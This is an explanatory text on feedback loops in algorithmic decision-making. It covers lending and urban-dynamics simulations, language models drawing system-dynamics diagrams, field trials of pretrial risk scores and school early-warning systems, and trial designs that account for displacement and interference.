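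In the simulation, group B falls behind even if the bank changes nothing, and halving the cut-off leaves the scores almost the same. The lower cut-off therefore fails to close the gap, but it can hardly be said to have caused the gap. "Widens the gap" is accurate only in the sense that the gap grows in the years after the change.

### Changing the assumptions

The simulation is an illustration. Martin and colleagues chose its starting values to represent an average case, and some of its results depend on those values. If a year of payments added only 5 points to a score in the arithmetic above, Group B would lose 7 points a year on five-year loans and 1 point a year on ten-year loans, so longer loans would not raise both groups' scores. Longer loans would still be better than shorter ones for both groups, and they would still help Group B more, because it has more defaults to spread out.

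Even that ranking depends on the fixed payoff probability. In the model, someone with a 60 per cent chance of repaying over five years has the same chance over ten, although ten years allow more time for illness or unemployment. If Group B's risk of default stayed at 8 per cent a year however long the loan lasted, the benefit of longer loans would disappear. But longer loans usually mean smaller monthly payments, which might make default less likely. The bank would need evidence from outside the simulation to find out which effect is larger.

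The profit figures assume that each borrower pays an average of $1,000 a month. If that amount stays the same when the bank doubles the length of a loan, the borrower pays twice as much in total. That would help explain the bank's profit, and a borrower might reasonably object to the higher total even while her credit score was rising.

The fixed probability also makes the lower cut-off look safer than it probably is. Everyone in Group B repays with probability 0.6, whatever their score, so halving the cut-off never lets in anyone riskier than the existing borrowers. A real bank that halved its cut-off would lend to people it had good reason to turn down.

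People who default leave the model through a cloud, which modellers draw at the edge of the diagram. Their default lowers the group's average score, but the simulation doesn't track what happens to them afterwards, such as paying more for a flat or being refused a loan for a van. New applicants arrive from another cloud, which never runs out, although in a small town the supply would. Keeping defaulters in the model would make any policy that produces many defaults look worse.

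Martin and colleagues also say the result illustrates the principle that structural changes tend to be more powerful than changes to parameters. The example supports this only weakly, because the whole benefit in the arithmetic above came from raising *y* from 5 to 10 for everyone, which changes a parameter and adds no loop. Tying the length of a loan to the score may direct the benefit to people who need it, but a simulation would have to compare that rule with longer loans for all to show what the loop contributes.

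The most robust conclusion is that two policies can earn a bank the same profit but affect its borrowers quite differently. This conclusion doesn't require a 20-year simulation, and it doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because profits and credit scores measure different things.

### One step, with real credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, reached a similar conclusion by following borrowers for a single round of lending. They asked whether rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group actually help it. In their model, a person with score *x* repays with probability *ρ*(*x*), so people with lower scores are riskier. The expected change in that person's score after getting a loan is

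Δ(*x*) = *c*₊*ρ*(*x*) + *c*₋(1 − *ρ*(*x*)),

where *c*₊ is the gain from repaying and *c*₋ the loss from defaulting. They set these at +75 and −150 points, which means that a loan raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank's own break-even point is higher. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it wants a repayment chance above 80 per cent.

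People with between a two-thirds and an 80 per cent chance of repaying would benefit from a loan that the bank doesn't want to make. A rule that pushes the bank to lend more can help them, but it can also lead the bank to lend too much. In a group of 100 applicants, for example, 20 might have a 95 per cent chance of repaying, 30 a 70 per cent chance and 50 a 40 per cent chance. The average score of all 100 rises by about 13 points if the bank lends to the safest 20 and by 15 if it lends to the safest 50, but falls by 3 if it lends to 80.

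The paper compares a bank that only maximises profit with banks that follow one of two fairness rules. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Either rule can raise, lower or leave unchanged the disadvantaged group's average score. The profit-maximising bank never lowers it, provided that the ratio of the loss from a default to the gain from repayment is higher for the bank than for the borrower. Demographic parity is more likely to do harm when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then sets the shared lending rate mostly to suit the majority.

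Liu, Dean and colleagues tried the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, demographic parity led it to lend so much to Black applicants that their average score fell. None of the rules lowered that average when a default cost ten times the profit. Whether demographic parity did harm therefore depended on the bank's costs, which aren't part of the rule's definition.

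These scores and repayment rates are real, which makes the result more convincing than the 20-year simulation. But the researchers chose the score changes and assumed that being refused a loan does not change an applicant's score on average. They deliberately stopped after one round because, over longer periods, changes in the wider economy might outweigh the effect of the lending rule. The same problem is a reason for caution about year 20 of the simulation.

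They propose instead that the bank choose the lending rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. This requires an accurate model of how loans affect people. But if the bank has underestimated a group's ability to repay, it has been lending the group too little, and the ordinary fairness rules have more room to help.

Later researchers extended the simulations to many rounds. *ML-fairness-gym*, which Google released in 2020, simulates lending, college admissions, vaccine allocation and the inspection of sites for incidents. It uses artificial groups, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes. *FairSense* (2025) examines how a lending system that satisfies demographic parity when deployed can become unfair as its decisions change people's credit scores. It also examines which features of the system and its surroundings matter most.

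### The quarrel over *Urban Dynamics*

System dynamicists had already argued publicly over whose assumptions go into a model. In 1968 John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, became a professor at MIT and began talking to Forrester, who had never worked on cities. Their collaboration led to a computer model of how a city's industry, housing and population grow and decay, which Forrester published in 1969 as *Urban Dynamics*.

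The model's most controversial result was that building more low-cost housing makes the city poorer. In the simulation, such housing takes up land that employers could have used and attracts poor people who need jobs. They keep arriving until conditions are bad enough to stop the flow, and the city's poverty increases the demand for still more low-cost housing. Forrester also tested job programmes, training for the lowest-paid and federal subsidies, and judged all four policies to be somewhere between useless and very harmful, even for the poor.

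Many people were furious. Forrester, quoted on the web page *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved*, recalled an MIT professor of social science saying that he didn't care whether the conclusions were right or wrong. Martin and colleagues, citing a 2019 essay by Kevin Baker, report a better argument from other critics, who held that the model reflected the assumptions and worldviews of Forrester and his collaborators and neglected those of people who lived in cities or had different politics.

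A critic of a model has to find a doubtful assumption that its result depends on, because the modellers' politics don't make it false. One candidate in *Urban Dynamics* is its treatment of condemned and empty buildings, which it counts as homes that can attract newcomers because it has no separate category for them. The simulated city therefore already has more low-cost homes than poor households when the building programme begins, so it is no surprise that building more does little good.

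The model's boundary also excludes the lives poor families led before they moved to the city. A family that leaves a worse place for a new flat may be better off, even if their arrival lowers the city's average income. Forrester accepted that a programme for one city can succeed only if it eventually raises the quality of life in the country as a whole. But a model of one city can't measure that, so it can't support such a sweeping verdict on low-cost housing.

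### Checking a model of something that happens once

Weather forecasters can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened, but Boston has had only one history, and several different sets of feedback loops might reproduce it equally well. Forrester didn't estimate his models statistically from historical data. He thought people already had most of the information they needed but couldn't see what it implied.

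Forrester's answer to sceptics was that nobody can avoid using models. A legislator who votes for a housing programme has a mental model of what it will do, which is vague, probably inconsistent and impossible for anyone else to inspect. Others can examine an equation and object to it, and critics could identify how *Urban Dynamics* treated empty buildings because Forrester had written it down. This is a good argument for making assumptions explicit, but it doesn't show that the explicit model is more accurate than the legislator's hunch. Officials may also trust a precise-looking curve more than a hunch.

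Modellers have also developed tests. Schoenberg and colleagues list the main guides to them, including work by Forrester and Peter Senge (1980) and Yaman Barlas (1996). Modellers can try extreme values. If the bank sets its cut-off above the highest possible score, new loans should stop and the stock of borrowers should gradually fall to zero. They can also change the model's boundary, for example by keeping defaulters in the model, and see whether the preferred policy changes. A model can pass such tests and still be wrong, but modellers can use a failure to decide where to look for errors.

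A stronger reply is that many of the events in a city's history happen thousands of times, even though the history as a whole happens only once. A bank can't rerun 20 years of lending, but it can measure how often people default on loans of different lengths, and it could offer different lengths to similar applicants at random. In the lending example, that measurement would settle whether the main assumption behind the case for longer loans is true. Simulation therefore complements experiment by helping to identify which quantity is worth measuring.

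Martin and colleagues advise modellers who lack data to ask the people involved for a plausible range of values, then check how the results vary across it. This helps with uncertainty about numbers, but less with a feedback loop that nobody thought to include, or with the difficulty Törnberg raised, that people may change how the system works while the equations stay the same. After *Urban Dynamics*, some system dynamicists began building models together with the people they affect, partly to find missing loops (see "Where the system ends and who draws the line").

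### Language models that draw the diagrams

Few people who build machine-learning systems can read a stock-and-flow diagram. *SYMBIOSIS* (Sethi, Martin and Klu, 2025) presents a Google Research platform meant to remove this obstacle. The platform collects published system dynamics models in a searchable library, sorted by topic and by the United Nations' development goals. Gemini, a language model, answers questions about the models in ordinary English and helps users build new ones from a description of a problem.

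Many published diagrams exist only as pictures, so the platform also uses Gemini to turn them into data. Gemini receives descriptions and examples of what variables, links and loops look like, with instructions to list each of them, explain its reasoning and locate each element in the picture. Sethi and colleagues couldn't confirm that Gemini had carried out the last step. They tested the assistant only briefly, and expected that a smaller model trained specifically to read diagrams would do better.

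Other researchers have tested language models on such work more thoroughly. In March 2025 Schoenberg and colleagues gave 11 models short descriptions of causes and effects to turn into diagrams, and also checked whether they followed instructions about the result. The best model scored 92.9 per cent overall. Some models made a common mistake that human students also make: they did not correctly use a plus sign for a link where a fall in one quantity caused a fall in another.

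Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, used a wider range of tests:

| Task | Best overall score |
|---|---|
| Building causal loop diagrams | 88.7% |
| Building stock-and-flow models | 63% |
| Discussing an existing model | 94.1% |

Many of the diagram tests use nonsense words as variables, so the language model can't rely on what it already knows. Two of the seven models tested got all of the basic translation tests right. The models did much worse when they had to read about a real situation, such as a pandemic, and draw the causes that experts consider essential. None passed more than one of the three diagram tests of this kind, although three is too few to conclude much. Some language models could identify every error in a faulty stock-and-flow model when asked to discuss it, but none repaired more than three of the seven errors.

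Labs have since released stronger models, so these scores are probably out of date, but the difference between the tasks matters more. Turning a paragraph into a diagram tests only whether the two match, and the paragraph may itself be wrong about why people miss court. The tests on real situations are closer to what a county or a bank needs, but they ignore any extra links a language model adds, so they wouldn't reveal that a model had drawn too many.

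Language models sometimes add unsupported links to a diagram. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) asked models to add new information to an existing diagram while keeping everything already in it. The best commercial models passed all eight tests. Of the models Leitch ran on a desktop computer, the best overall passed only one, though a limit on how much text it could take in may have contributed. The desktop models tended to drop old links and invent new ones that completed a feedback loop. A user could end up with a diagram that shows policy resistance nobody had described.

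Language models also learn their causal theories from published text. Schoenberg and colleagues point out that this text underrepresents children, older people, indigenous societies and places with little internet access. If a language model is asked why cities decay, its diagram may reflect Forrester's work more than the experience of people who lived in low-cost housing. Metcalf and Schoenberg include freedom from bias among the principles for their tests but have not yet written a test for it.

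## What field studies of deployed systems have measured

A simulation can show what a feedback loop would do if it existed. To find out whether it exists, researchers have to study a court, school or hospital that uses a model and estimate what would have happened without the model. They may find that staff ignored the model, that staff used it and outcomes stayed the same, or that outcomes changed as the institution intended. They may also find that people responded to the model in ways that then altered the outcome. The argument from complex systems depends most on that last finding, which is also the hardest to establish.

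### One risk score in two court systems

A trial in Utah provides clear evidence that a risk score can change judges' decisions. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyse 9,855 cases from four counties, counting only each defendant's first arrest during the study. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. It rates the risk of a missed court date and of a new arrest from the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and local rules turn the ratings into a recommendation. The researchers chose at random which defendants' results the judge would see. They also had the PSA's recommendation for the other defendants, so they could compare like with like. The paper's figures give these rates of release without cash bail:

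| PSA recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Something stricter | 14.7% | 15.6% |
| All defendants | 18.3% | 23.6% |

The overall difference is 5.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects consistent with the data) of about 3.7 to 6.9 points. Most of the change was among defendants whom the PSA recommended releasing, as we would expect if judges read the recommendation and sometimes followed it. Judges still refused to release 72 per cent of those defendants without cash.

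New arrests barely differed between the two groups. Within two years, police had arrested or cited about 16 per cent of the defendants whose scores the judge didn't see and 17 per cent of those whose scores the judge saw, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The release figures describe what the judge ordered, but some defendants stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an earlier charge. The 5.3-point rise in release orders may therefore overstate how many more people were freed.

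An earlier trial of the PSA, in Dane County, had a different result. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed preliminary data from 1,891 cases, in which the judge received the PSA only if the case number ended in an even digit. Judges released 74.8 per cent of defendants on a signed promise to return when they had no score, and 74.4 per cent when they had one. The true effect could be about four points in either direction. New arrests over the following year were also about the same, at 28.0 per cent without the score and 27.3 per cent with it.

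The trial can't establish whether Dane County's judges ignored the score, because a judge who reads it and already agrees with it produces the same data as one who disregards it. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average. With the score, the share of women released on a signature rose from 79 to 84 per cent, while the share of men fell from 74 to 72. Imai and colleagues call their evidence of a difference between the sexes suggestive, and neither change is large enough to rule out chance.

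The two court systems also had very different baselines. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the Dane County trial, found that when judges there disagreed with the PSA, the PSA was usually harsher. In Utah the judges were usually harsher. A recommendation to release people can change more decisions in a court that demands cash from four in five defendants than in one that already releases three-quarters of them on a signature.

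The judges' other information differed too. In Utah they decided from a file, without a hearing, and had little information beyond the charges, the police officer's account and any criminal history they looked up. In Dane County they could also hear from lawyers on both sides. Either difference might explain why the score mattered more in Utah, and two trials are too few to tell which one does.

### Recommendations that staff set aside

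A large Swiss pilot, published in 2009, is a clearer case of people ignoring a tool. Behncke and others randomly chose which employment caseworkers could use software that recommended a programme for each jobseeker. The software ranked programmes by their estimated effect on that person, which is what critics of risk scores want such tools to do. According to the summary by Liu and colleagues, the caseworkers largely ignored it. The pilot is therefore good evidence that software can fail because people don't use it, but it doesn't show whether the recommended programmes would have helped.

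Use of a system can also vary within one institution. Virginia's risk assessment for sentencing has a reputation as a national model, yet *Judging Risk*, a study of the state's sentencing data, found that judges' use of it was "highly variable". The judges it surveyed were also quite divided about risk assessment. An average effect for the state could therefore hide large differences between courtrooms.

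Staff sometimes have good reasons to ignore a model. Many American hospitals use a model sold by the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Liu and colleagues report that when Wong and others tested the model in 2021 on patients outside its training data, it missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis, even though it produced alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. If 7 in every 100 patients had sepsis, for example, only about two of the 18 patients with alerts would have it. A nurse who learned to discount the 16 false alerts might well discount the two correct ones too.

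That study measured the model's accuracy, not its effect on patients. Even an inaccurate alert system could save lives by sending a doctor to the right bed sooner, or lead to deaths by drawing staff away from sicker patients. Other sepsis tools seem to have done better. Liu and colleagues cite systems that led to more treatment, and another whose introduction coincided with lower mortality. The mortality evidence compares the periods before and after the tool was introduced, so it can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of other improvements at the hospital around the same time.

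### Schools and universities that used the scores

Since 2012 Wisconsin has run the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labels about 11 per cent of pupils high risk and 6 per cent moderate risk, and the state advises schools to help the high-risk pupils first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used the records of about 215,000 pupils to examine the accuracy and effect of the system's predictions.

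The labels sort pupils well by their likelihood of graduating on time. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk pupils did so, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk pupils and under 70 per cent of high-risk pupils. To estimate the effect of a label, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing pupils whose scores fell just above and just below the cut-off between two labels. These pupils are almost alike, so if their graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the label probably caused it.

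| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

The estimated effect of the high-risk label, about five points, would be impressive if it were certain, since it is roughly the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the interval also includes zero and a small harm, so the result is inconclusive rather than a finding of no effect. Although the study had a decade of statewide data, fewer than 2,000 pupils were close enough to that cut-off to be informative.

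Lack of use doesn't easily explain the uncertain result, because the analysis included only districts that logged in to see their scores, about two-thirds of them each year. Logging in is only a first step, though, and Perdomo and colleagues suspect that schools lacked the guidance and money to help the students who were labeled.

The comparison also applies only to pupils near the cut-off. It doesn't measure the effect on pupils at much higher risk, who may have received more attention or been harder to help. It leaves out any benefit shared by pupils on both sides of the cut-off, such as help from a new counsellor hired because a school had so many high-risk pupils. And if counsellors moved their time from moderate-risk pupils to high-risk ones, the estimated gain for high-risk pupils includes the moderate-risk pupils' losses.

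Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools need individual predictions at all. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district. Of the 11 per cent of pupils rated most at risk, 61 per cent graduated when the first model chose the group and 68 per cent when the second did. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so each group would contain roughly 7,150. If help raised every pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping either group would produce about 360 extra graduates.

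This argument assumes that help works equally well for the pupils on both lists, which nobody has measured. The simpler list would also miss struggling pupils in good schools. Still, the argument is a serious challenge to scoring pupils individually, because the state could direct money to whole schools instead.

Two trials, both summarised by Perdomo and colleagues, randomised schools instead of comparing pupils, so they could detect school-wide effects. The larger one, by Faria and others, covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. After a year, schools with an early warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but the trial detected no effect on suspensions or low grades. The schools had serious trouble putting the systems into practice, so the trial partly measured the effect of poor implementation. Mac Iver and others reached similar conclusions from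 41 schools over two years.

Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* evaluates a programme that gave low-income students, and students whose parents hadn't been to university, an extra adviser, help planning a degree, and early alerts based partly on predictive analytics. The most encouraging result in education comes from Georgia State University, where 68 per cent of the students in the programme graduated within six years, compared with 61 per cent of those who received only the usual advice. With 964 students and a p-value of 0.018, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 1 to 13 percentage points.

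Liu and colleagues cite the Georgia State figure in their introduction without giving the trial's overall result. The trial followed 10,037 students at 11 universities, and the graduation rate was 70 per cent both with and without the programme. Even if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be about an 18 per cent chance of a result as striking as Georgia State's at one or more of the 11 universities.

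There are also reasons to think the Georgia State effect was real. The university ran the programme for six years, while the others stopped after three. It also led the project, which was modelled on Georgia State's earlier reforms. But it is puzzling that the graduation rate rose by 15 percentage points among Black students and by only one point among the rest. Advisers recorded about 11 per cent more interventions for Black students, which seems too small a difference to explain the gap.

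Even if all seven points are real, we can't credit them to prediction. Most of the new advisers had no more than 150 students each, far fewer than usual. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of how Georgia State's advisers used their own judgement, notes that the programme used advising meetings as well as algorithmic warnings to identify students to support. A university that hired the advisers but did not use the software might have done as well. The trial would have needed a third group, with advisers but no alerts, to test this.

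### Laws that arrived with a score

New Jersey is often cited as a success for risk assessment. On January 1, 2017, the state introduced the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and at the same time all but abolished money bail, allowed judges to detain people without bail, set up a monitoring programme and limited how long prosecutors and courts could take over a case. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019) compared the results with those predicted from earlier trends. Fewer people than expected went to jail after an arrest, more went free without conditions, and defendants spent less of the following month in jail. The number who spent ten days or more in jail fell by a third, according to Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains*.

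This effect was intended and probably large, but it should be attributed to the whole reform package. Before the reform, 12 per cent of the people in New Jersey's jails were there only because they couldn't pay bail of $2,500 or less. In 2017 judges set money bail as an initial condition three times. Many of the people once held on low bail would have gone home under the new law whatever their PSA score. The average wait for a first hearing also fell from 5.7 days to 1.2, which would shorten jail stays even if no judge looked at the PSA.

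The evaluation also came close to measuring a feedback effect. Police officers began to issue more summonses, which let people go home with a court date, and to seek fewer warrants, which put them in jail. Arrests for the least serious public-order offences fell. A reform of what happens after arrest therefore seems to have changed whom the police arrested, and so whom the courts would later assess.

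The change was the opposite of policy resistance. Arrests of minor offenders went down in New Jersey, whereas police in the previous section's imaginary county filled the emptied jail with minor offenders. One possible reason is that seeking a warrant now took officers more time. The state also adjusted its guidelines, which at first allowed officers to seek a warrant if either of the PSA's two risk scores was 4 or higher. After five months it lowered the threshold to 3. The score's effect can't be isolated, because officers were also responding to new procedures and a new bail law.

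In a 2018 study of more than a million criminal cases, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky's 2011 law requiring judges to consider risk scores changed how they set bail but increased releases only slightly. Much of the change wore off over the next few years as judges went back to their old habits, so an evaluation of the first year alone would have overestimated the law's lasting effect.

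An adaptive system should produce this kind of drift, so the Kentucky results give some support for studying deployments over several years. But a return to old habits fits Pareto's picture of society at least as well as Buckley's. An even simpler explanation may be that people pay attention to a new rule for a while and then go back to what they know. Stevenson's study also had no random assignment, so other changes in the courts may have contributed.

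### Simulated loops and measured ones

Most of the evidence for feedback loops so far comes from simulations. The runaway patrols in Oakland, the borrowers who game a bank's model and the credit scores that diverge over 20 years were all simulated, some of them starting from real data. Field studies have mostly measured single links in a loop, such as whether a score changes a decision.

Perdomo and colleagues tested directly for a performative effect in Wisconsin. The warning system calculates its score from a pupil's records, so the score should add almost nothing to a good forecast that already uses those records. If adding the score still improves the forecast, somebody probably acted on it and changed the pupil's chance of graduating. This test could detect effects that the comparison at the cut-offs would miss, but it also could not rule out that the predictions had no effect.

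Ordinary prediction error can easily be mistaken for feedback. Wisconsin's scores consistently underestimate pupils' chances of graduating, as self-negating predictions would. White pupils with a score of about 0.35, for instance, graduated about 80 per cent of the time. But that 45-point gap is about nine times the estimated effect of a high-risk label, so most of it is probably due to poor calibration.

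A high-risk label could also cause the dropout it predicts if it makes teachers or pupils give up. Students in Wisconsin told The Markup that the labels were discouraging, and one said of pupils marked high risk, "you're not even giving them a chance" (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). The comparison at the cut-off would include that harm along with any benefit from extra help. Its estimate is positive, so the label probably didn't do much more harm than good near the cut-off, though it could still have discouraged some pupils while helping others.

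The main field evidence on policing is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler published in 2018. Officers received patrol maps from predictive software on some days and from the department's crime analysts on others. The share of arrests from each racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two. This suggests the software was no more biased than the analysts, but the analysts may have had the same biases, and the trial did not compare either with patrols that used no map.

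The Los Angeles result doesn't refute the Oakland simulation. The Los Angeles software forecast crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report wherever the patrols are. The simulation concerned drug crime, which police mostly find by looking for it. The two kinds of map also alternated in the same neighbourhoods, so any distortion that built up in the crime records would have affected both kinds.

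### Could the loops be too slow to see?

Researchers who expect strong feedback can reply that most of these studies were too short. Fybish and Susnjak cite an argument that a feedback loop's effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. This is a reasonable objection to the trial in 73 schools, which lasted a year, and to the first results from Dane County, which followed defendants for 12 months.

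In Wisconsin, the feedback loop between the model's scores and its training data had barely completed one cycle after nearly a decade. The state retrains the model every year on the five most recent year groups whose graduation results it knows. Pupils scored in eighth grade in the autumn of 2013 were due to graduate in 2018, so about five years passed before their results could affect a new model. The 2020–21 model was trained on five year groups, only three of which had received scores. If a high-risk label raised graduation rates by five percentage points, that model would have predicted a graduation rate about three points higher for similar pupils than a model trained only on pupils without scores.

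A longer study would not always help. In Utah and Dane County, the same judges decided cases with and without the score. If seeing hundreds of scores gradually changed a judge's idea of a dangerous defendant, she would apply the new idea to everybody, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the change even after 20 years. ("Testing an intervention when its surroundings adapt" covers designs that avoid this problem.) The college trial may have a similar problem. Universities reported that they had simplified some degree plans and changed how they advised students, which could also have helped students outside the programme and so reduced the measured difference.

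In long studies, a model's effects are hard to isolate because more things change for other reasons. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts in the data that a model causes from those with outside causes, such as a hospital's ageing patient population. Over ten years, a hospital would see many shifts of both kinds, and its records alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

The reply also explains only why a loop might be hard to detect, and gives no reason to think that the loop exists or is strong. The first bank's default rate doubled from 20 to 40 per cent because every one-point rise in the forecast raised defaults by half a point. If each point had raised defaults by only a twentieth of a point, the rate would have settled at about 21 per cent, however long the bank waited.

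The court trials suggest that some loops are of this weaker sort. In Utah, the score raised releases without cash bail by 5.3 percentage points. Even if each of those releases changed a person's chance of a new arrest by ten points, the overall arrest rate would move by only about half a point. New arrests add to a defendant's criminal record and can raise later PSA scores, but the loop would start from that small change. In Dane County, the change in bail decisions was too small to detect, so such a loop had even less to amplify.

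This reasoning covers only feedback that passes through the bail decision. An effect on plea bargaining could stay on a defendant's record for years, but a comparison of bail orders would not detect it. Predictive policing also differs because its feedback loop may repeat after every patrol. A small bias could grow over thousands of repetitions, and a trial would have to keep its two sets of records separate to test whether it does.

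## Testing an intervention when its surroundings adapt

Random assignment makes the groups in a large trial alike on average, so a clear difference in their later outcomes probably comes from the treatment. But random assignment doesn't stop one group from affecting the other. This was the weakness of the Los Angeles policing trial, where the groups shared crime records.

A trial is a good guide to full deployment only if three further assumptions hold. First, one person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption interference. They usually combine the assumption with the requirement, discussed earlier, that the treatment be one definite thing, and call the two together the stable unit treatment value assumption. Second, the surroundings during the trial must resemble those afterwards. Third, researchers must wait long enough to see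 the lasting effect. Any of these assumptions may fail if people adapt to a tool and to one another.

### Two hundred applicants for 100 jobs

Suppose 200 equally qualified people apply for 100 jobs, and researchers give a randomly chosen half of them an AI tool that improves their applications. Employers hire 60 of those with the tool and 40 of those without it, an apparent gain of 20 percentage points. But if all 200 applicants get the tool, the hiring rate is 50 per cent, the same as if nobody had it, because there are still only 100 jobs.

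The trial compared the people who had the tool with people whom the tool had harmed. Let *Y*(*d*, *s*) be the percentage hired among people with treatment *d* (1 with the tool, 0 without) when a share *s* of all applicants has it. The example then contains four different effects:

| Effect | Comparison | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The gap in the trial | *Y*(1, ½) − *Y*(0, ½) | 60 − 40 = +20 |
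| On people without the tool, when half have it | *Y*(0, ½) − *Y*(0, 0) | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| On people with the tool, when half have it | *Y*(1, ½) − *Y*(0, 0) | 60 − 50 = +10 |
| Of giving the tool to everyone | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | 50 − 50 = 0 |

The first row is relevant to an applicant who knows that half of the other applicants have the tool, while a government considering buying it for everybody needs the last row.

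The zero net gain depends on the number of jobs being fixed. If the tool helped employers fill vacancies that would otherwise have stayed empty, some of the gain would remain. Employers might also find people who suited the work better, a benefit that a count of hires would not include.

### Displacement in French labour markets

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) measured this kind of displacement in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* The French government was paying private agencies to give intensive job-search help to graduates under 30 who had been out of work for at least six months. The researchers first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers who would be offered help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent). They then randomly chose which job seekers in each market would get the offer.

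After eight months, job seekers who were offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those in the same areas who were not. But those who were not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job seekers in areas where the agencies helped nobody. Relative to those untouched areas, an offer therefore raised the chance of having a long-term job by about 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In an ordinary trial, with no untouched areas, the estimated effect would have been 2.5 points.

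The estimate of displacement is uncertain and significant only at the 10 per cent level. Displacement was stronger where jobs were scarce, as the researchers' economic model predicted, but it appeared mainly among men, which they hadn't expected and couldn't explain. They found no clear sign that displacement grew with the share of people offered help. The trial was poorly suited to detecting such growth, because eligible graduates made up only 19 per cent of young job seekers. Offering help to three-quarters of these graduates instead of a quarter raised the treated share of all young job seekers by less than ten percentage points.

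The agencies also adapted during the experiment. In July 2008 the labour ministry invited bids for a separate scheme that paid them better. The agencies almost stopped delivering the first programme and began enrolling people from its comparison group in the new scheme, so Crépon and colleagues had to leave the later groups of job seekers out of their analysis.

Limited staff can cause interference, as competition for jobs does. Liu and colleagues describe a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but was ineffective in a larger trial. The charity that ran it had few staff, so each extra patient meant slower help for the others. A county that tests court reminders on 50 defendants could likewise overestimate how well they would work for everyone if one clerk makes all the calls.

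### Designs that help

Researchers can choose a design to suit the kind of response they expect.

| Design | What it identifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise whole courts, schools or markets | The effect of giving everyone in a place the tool, including their effects on one another | Needs many places |
| Randomise the share treated in each place, then the people | The same, plus the effect on people without the tool | Needs even more places |
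| Introduce the tool in a random order of places | The effect compared with places still waiting | The comparison ends when the last place starts |
| Switch the tool on and off at random times | The short-term effect on a whole place | Lasting effects carry over into the off periods |
| Study the process through interviews and observation | How people use, resist or work around the tool | Gives no estimate of what would have happened without it |
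| Follow people for years | Whether the effect grows, fades or reverses | Delay, lost participants and perhaps an obsolete tool |

When a state randomises courts instead of defendants, defendants in each court share the same judges, lawyers and jail, so the comparison includes their effects on one another. But the estimate is less precise, because cases in the same court tend to turn out alike and each extra case adds less information. If researchers take *m* cases from each court, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between courts, they must divide the total number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* to get the effective sample size. With 20 courts, 500 cases in each and *ρ* = 0.02, the 10,000 cases give an effective sample size of about 910. A trial of that size would have at most an even chance of detecting the 5.3-point rise in release orders that researchers found in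 Utah.

Effects can also spread from one place to another, for example if the same lawyers work in two courts. Crépon and colleagues checked for this by excluding a region dominated by one large city, where treated and untreated areas were next to each other, and their results still held.

Officials often like a staggered roll-out because every court gets the tool in the end. But the results can mislead an analyst if the tool's effect grows over time. Suppose a tool prevents 2 missed hearings per 100 defendants in its first year and 6 per 100 in its second. Court A starts in year one and court B in year two. Between those years, missed hearings fall by 4 per 100 in A and by 2 per 100 in B. An analyst who uses A as the comparison for B will conclude that the tool caused 2 extra missed hearings per 100 in B, although it helped in both courts. Comparing B only with courts that haven't started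 yet avoids the error, but this is impossible once every court has the tool.

Switching a system on and off works best when its effects come and go quickly, as they do when drivers follow a navigation app. If a score lowers detention by six percentage points in the weeks when judges see it, and half of that effect carries over into the other weeks, the measured effect will be only three points. Researchers can leave a gap between periods to let short-lived effects fade, but this won't help if the tool has permanently changed a judge's habits.

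Process studies can reveal responses that nobody thought to measure. *From complex social interventions to interventions in complex social systems* (Moore, Evans and colleagues, 2018) cites research on food rules in English schools, where pupils had set up an "underground business selling junk food". Canteen sales figures would not have shown this. But interviews alone can't establish how much junk food the pupils would have eaten without the rules.

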